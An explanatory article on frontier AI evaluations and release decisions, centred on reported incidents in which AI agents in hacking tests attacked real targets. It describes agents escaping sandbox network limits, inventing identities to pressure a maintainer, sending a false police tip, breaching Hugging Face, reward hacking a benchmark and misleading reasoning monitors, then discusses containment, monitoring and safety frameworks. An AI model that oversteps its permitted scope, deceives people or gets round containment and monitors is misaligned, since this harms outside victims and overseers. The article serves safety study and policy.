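UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

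Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. This suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions, from internal use as well as evaluations. Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip also became public that month. An instruction to hack can't easily explain the tip, since sending it involved no hacking.

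### How far the harm was unprompted

The press called UK AISI's incident "unprompted", as in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That label is only partly right, because the testers had asked the agents to hack, though not to attack these victims. The three organisations had also set up their tests differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
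| Internet access | blocked, but agents broke through | open by mistake | open on purpose |
| Instructions | exploit an assigned program | retrieve hidden information in a "simulation", with no limits on where to look | solve a practice network, with no explicit ban on deceiving people |
| Protections missing | filters, the product's instructions, review of risky actions, monitoring of reasoning | filters and monitoring | developers' cyber filters, purpose-built live monitoring |

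A sensible new employee who believed that everything they could reach was simulated might well attack a website with the target's name, but they would probably stop to ask before publishing malware on what looked like a public registry.

OpenAI's agents have less excuse, because they had to break through a barrier first. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools. It hadn't forbidden them to deceive strangers, but most employees would know not to do that without being told.

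The incidents are therefore evidence about what agents tend to do in one narrow situation, when they have a hacking goal and can't reach it by the intended route. They are much weaker evidence that an agent updating printers would attack another company. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Even within hacking tests, the rate depends heavily on the circumstances. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, with a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first figure is an average across many models and tasks, and most of those tasks probably never put a model in that position. Neither figure estimates how often Claude causes harm when customers use it.

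### What they showed about ability and safeguards

The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a success on a practice network, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company's defences. But a large group of agents carried it out, and Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. The budget for a capability test should therefore include the number of agents that can share their work, as well as the tokens each one gets.

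The same attack made the ExploitGym scores less trustworthy, because reward hacking could have inflated them.

Anthropic's incidents provide less evidence about the limits of models' abilities, because Claude used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. The break-ins depended largely on the victims' weak defences. They still caused harm, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed it before Anthropic contacted them.

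None of the incidents tested the safeguards on released models, because the testers had switched those safeguards off and no human attacker was trying to get past them. The developers later tried some of the safeguards on the incidents. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked its three main incidents, and that Claude Code's filters on risky actions would have blocked two. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the product's harness and standing instructions.

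These results are reassuring about products, although they cover attacks the developers already knew about. They are less reassuring about the developers' own research, where models often run without the same protections. UK AISI concludes that harm can come from capable agents used in internal research as well as from people misusing public models.

### A misconfigured test or a badly behaved model?

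In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been misinformed about the internet, and practice networks often contain realistic details, so a real-looking target wasn't clear evidence that anything was wrong. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. To test those statements, researchers used *resampling*. They took a transcript up to a certain point, changed the evidence in it, let the model continue many times and compared how often it attacked.

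Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, though it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

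The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main mistake seems to have been thinking it had permission. The internal research model carried on attacking in most of its replays, so its decision to stop in the original incident, which Anthropic had cited as encouraging in July, may have been luck.

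In a follow-up experiment on its incident, UK AISI edited Mythos 5's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall, The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

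This comparison is good evidence that the set-up alone doesn't explain the attacks, because the other models faced similar conditions and mostly didn't attack. It may exaggerate the difference between the models, since Mythos 5 produced the earlier part of the transcript and another model might be less inclined to continue it. But Mythos 5 also did worse in Anthropic's simulated recreation, where it took the severely harmful action 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

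In those simulations, the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate could therefore overstate how often they would act harmfully against a real target, unless they would wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

The misconfiguration explains how Claude's attacks could reach real victims, but not why Mythos 5 went ahead so much more readily than other models. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and it would have had little reason to do so if the incidents had revealed only a networking mistake.

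The classification could also have legal consequences. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. The draft requires developers to report certain serious events only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". On a plain reading, that would exempt the attack the sponsors cited. Exempting simulated harm makes sense, but a break-in at a real company does the same damage whether or not it happens during a test.

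### Containing the test

Testers have to contain a model before anyone knows how capable it is, so they should plan for one that would get the top score. If a test measures whether a model can break out of a well-defended network, it isn't safe to rely on a similar network to contain the model.

Evaluators need to review a test's own risks before running it, and again for each stronger model. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and can now resume most of the work.

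UK AISI now requires testers to justify giving a model internet access instead of allowing it by default. This makes cyber tests less realistic. Testers can restore some of the realism by supplying copies of useful tools and pages, but they have to guess in advance which ones a model will try to use. A low score on a test without internet access is therefore weaker evidence that the model can't do the task.

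OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. It designed the system assuming that any one layer might fail. The shared service that its agents exploited existed so they could install software. Removing such services closes an escape route but also denies the agents something a real attacker would have. OpenAI said in July that its first restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

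**Live monitoring.** OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a model's reasoning can mislead this kind of monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Testers should therefore also watch where data is going, since unusual data transfers are what alerted UK AISI.

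Someone also has to act on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Some pauses will interrupt harmless runs, especially in hacking tests, where permitted behaviour looks like an attack. An interrupted run should count as incomplete, since scoring it as a failure would make the model look less able than it is.

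ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. UK AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

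Deleting every unsolved task would be a mistake, because some may be hard but possible, and testers need those to measure the next model. Letting a model give up has a drawback too, because it may abandon a task it could have solved with more effort.

Clear limits in the prompt would also help. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Real attackers don't follow such limits, so the test would miss some of what they could do with the model. But if a model crossed a stated boundary, that would be clearer evidence of a propensity for unprompted harm.

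Testers can measure a model's ability without switching off every protection. A filter that stops the model from writing attack code would ruin a hacking test, but blocking attacks on anything except the practice target would leave most of the test intact. The main loss is that testers couldn't see how far the model would have got beyond that target.

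## Using the three results to decide on release

When deciding whether to release a model, it makes sense for a developer to start with the capability result for each harm, because that determines how strong the results on safeguards and unprompted harmful behaviour need to be.

### The order of the questions

If a helpful-only version of a model gives no useful help with nerve agents, even after thorough elicitation, weak safeguards on that subject may be tolerable, because an attacker who gets past them gains almost nothing. The developer still needs a margin for error, since someone may build a better harness after release. The margin should be wider for a model that anyone can download.

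If the model can give such help, or if testers can't rule it out, the safeguards must hold against the attackers in the threat model. A developer whose safeguards fail can strengthen them, restrict the model to vetted customers or delay the release. The developer also has to protect the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters.

The developer must also consider what harm the model could do by itself. If that harm could be serious, the developer needs evidence about the model's propensities and about containment, meaning the sandboxes, permissions and monitoring that limit what it can reach. For the worst harms, evidence that the model lacks the ability can still be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the argument that models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage to rest mainly on their limited abilities while the risk is merely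 plausible. This argument doesn't work for small harms such as sending the police a false tip, which almost any model can do.

Strong containment can partly make up for weak evidence on propensity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment as its access widens. A propensity result that is good enough for a model in a sealed sandbox may therefore be too weak for one that works on customers' computers.

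### When to test again

| What changed | Capability | Safeguards | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model further | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| The model got a new tool | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| More people got access | usually still valid | repeat with the new attackers | repeat for the new kinds of work |
| Someone found a new attack | usually still valid | repeat | usually still valid |

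Repeating every evaluation after each small update would be expensive, so developers set conditions for when to repeat them. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full capability assessment before its first outside release, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company thinks the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

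Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which isn't always the last one it released. Five successive improvements of 15% would make a model twice as capable, even if no single update looked large. Anthropic similarly compares a new public model with models whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

These conditions depend on the model becoming more capable, so they don't cover a new jailbreak for an unchanged model. To find new jailbreaks, a developer has to keep attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with its bounties on biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of all the bounty participants, and Anthropic considers the goal met. Such a system can retest a filter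 each time it changes, which would be slow and expensive with a bounty.

### What the developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders.

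OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, but later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

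OpenAI said in August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It has added some requirements separately, such as monitoring its more capable models during reinforcement learning, which takes roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

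Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds: helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping to develop new ones, sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do. It mostly thinks every developer should make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but it doesn't promise to follow this if other developers don't.

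Anthropic's original policy was stricter as written. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The current policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one and Anthropic still tests for them.

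Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to describing the full sequence. If a model reaches none of the listed capability levels, the company considers the risk acceptable. If it reaches a level for misuse, the company must judge that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model externally, and for the more serious levels it needs a safety case. Levels that concern the model's own behaviour also apply to high-risk use inside the company.

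One of these levels covers *stealth and situational awareness*, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and get round basic oversight. Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. But a model that understands its circumstances is good at recognising tests, so propensity results are least trustworthy at this level. It would be safer to require containment as well.

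### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires providers to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code covers propensities as well as capabilities. It calls for elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging, tests of whether people can get round the safeguards and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators.

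OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in Europe and California. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track manipulation, so the law seems to have widened what OpenAI has to assess.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

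### One decision: Fable 5.1

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, its threat level for help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the level for models that could replace the specialists needed to develop new ones.

The CB-1 judgement meant safeguards had to hold against individuals and small groups. Anthropic's policy calls for filters at least as robust as its first-generation classifiers, along with continual red-teaming, bounties and protection of the weights. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, therefore shipped with biological filters. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, so its safety depends more on Anthropic choosing its users well.

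A CB-2 judgement would not have blocked the release automatically. At that level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. The main difference is the attacker, and the policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The policy recommends that even such groups be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and a two-week red-team test would be poor evidence of that.

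Neither judgement covers what the model might do unasked. Anthropic had addressed that with a general argument in its August *Risk Report*, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and one other model. It judged severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed to be "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on propensity evidence, and a developer can't fix a weakness in that evidence by improving its biological filters.

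### Results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can follow this reasoning only if the developer publishes both its capability and safeguard results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) found that most companies published only one of the two. The researchers then tested four models, all now old. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They also turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

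| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if you see only the first column, and o1 looks like Gemini 1.5 Pro if you see only the second. But a thief who stole o1 and removed its refusals would get a much more knowledgeable assistant than one who did the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The numbers are rough, because answering chemistry questions is far from making a weapon and a model can comply without giving useful help, but they are enough to show that a regulator who looked at only one column could be misled.

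Publishing a high score measured before safeguards were added might help attackers identify the model most worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues would accept, at minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeds a preset threshold. This reveals less to attackers but makes it harder for readers to see how close the result was to the threshold.

### What outside testers need

To test a model's capabilities, outsiders need the helpful-only version and preferably permission to fine-tune it. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security.

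To evaluate safeguards, testers need access to the released product, and they also need to know which layer blocked each attempt and when the developer changes a filter. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack stopped working by chance or because of an update.

The most useful material for assessing a model's propensity for unprompted harmful behaviour is its reasoning and records of its real use. Wijk and colleagues could investigate why the agents attacked Hugging Face because they had the transcripts. A tester with only public access would have seen a released model behaving normally.

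Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive a nearly complete copy of the report. But the policy doesn't promise them access to the model, so they could notice that a test's budget was too small and still might have no way to rerun it. Review is mandatory if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, so they can arrive too late to affect a release.

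### Fixed numbers or overall judgement

Critics say that developers decide what the results mean after seeing them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic both promises a strong argument and judges whether it is strong. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks have changed since, but according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newest Google version still depends on internal judgement. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

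The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because other factors are slowing it down. The threshold for new weapons, by contrast, has become easier to reach. According to thezvi, the February version required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the July version includes damage comparable to it.

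The developers argue that fixed tests can give the wrong result. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because such tests could miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early, and because its best tests kept changing. Its rules had also required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) describes finishing one round three days late because staff were improving the elicitation, which broke the rule but produced a better test. On the influence-campaign test, a fixed cut-off might have placed Mythos 5.1 in the higher tier based on simulated users' opinions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic adds, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise its commitments, so they were never as binding as they seemed.

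The developers are right that a single score shouldn't decide a release automatically, but they could still say beforehand which result would worry them. No report in the expert exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could have announced that a 6 would trigger CB-2 protections unless an outside reviewer accepted its reasons for not applying them. This would still leave room for judgement.

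Google DeepMind uses similar "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look before a model reaches a dangerous level. But its framework gives no numbers for them, and if the company decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may respond by moving the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in one doubtful case. Ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like", so the company committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all new models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

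OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have now proposed limits that would apply across the industry. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^−(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, and better models have lower values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure any particular danger, so it can't replace a test of whether a model helps someone make a weapon. It could still be used to decide when to run such tests if outsiders could check the values,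 but they currently can't because OpenAI's published values come from its internal code.
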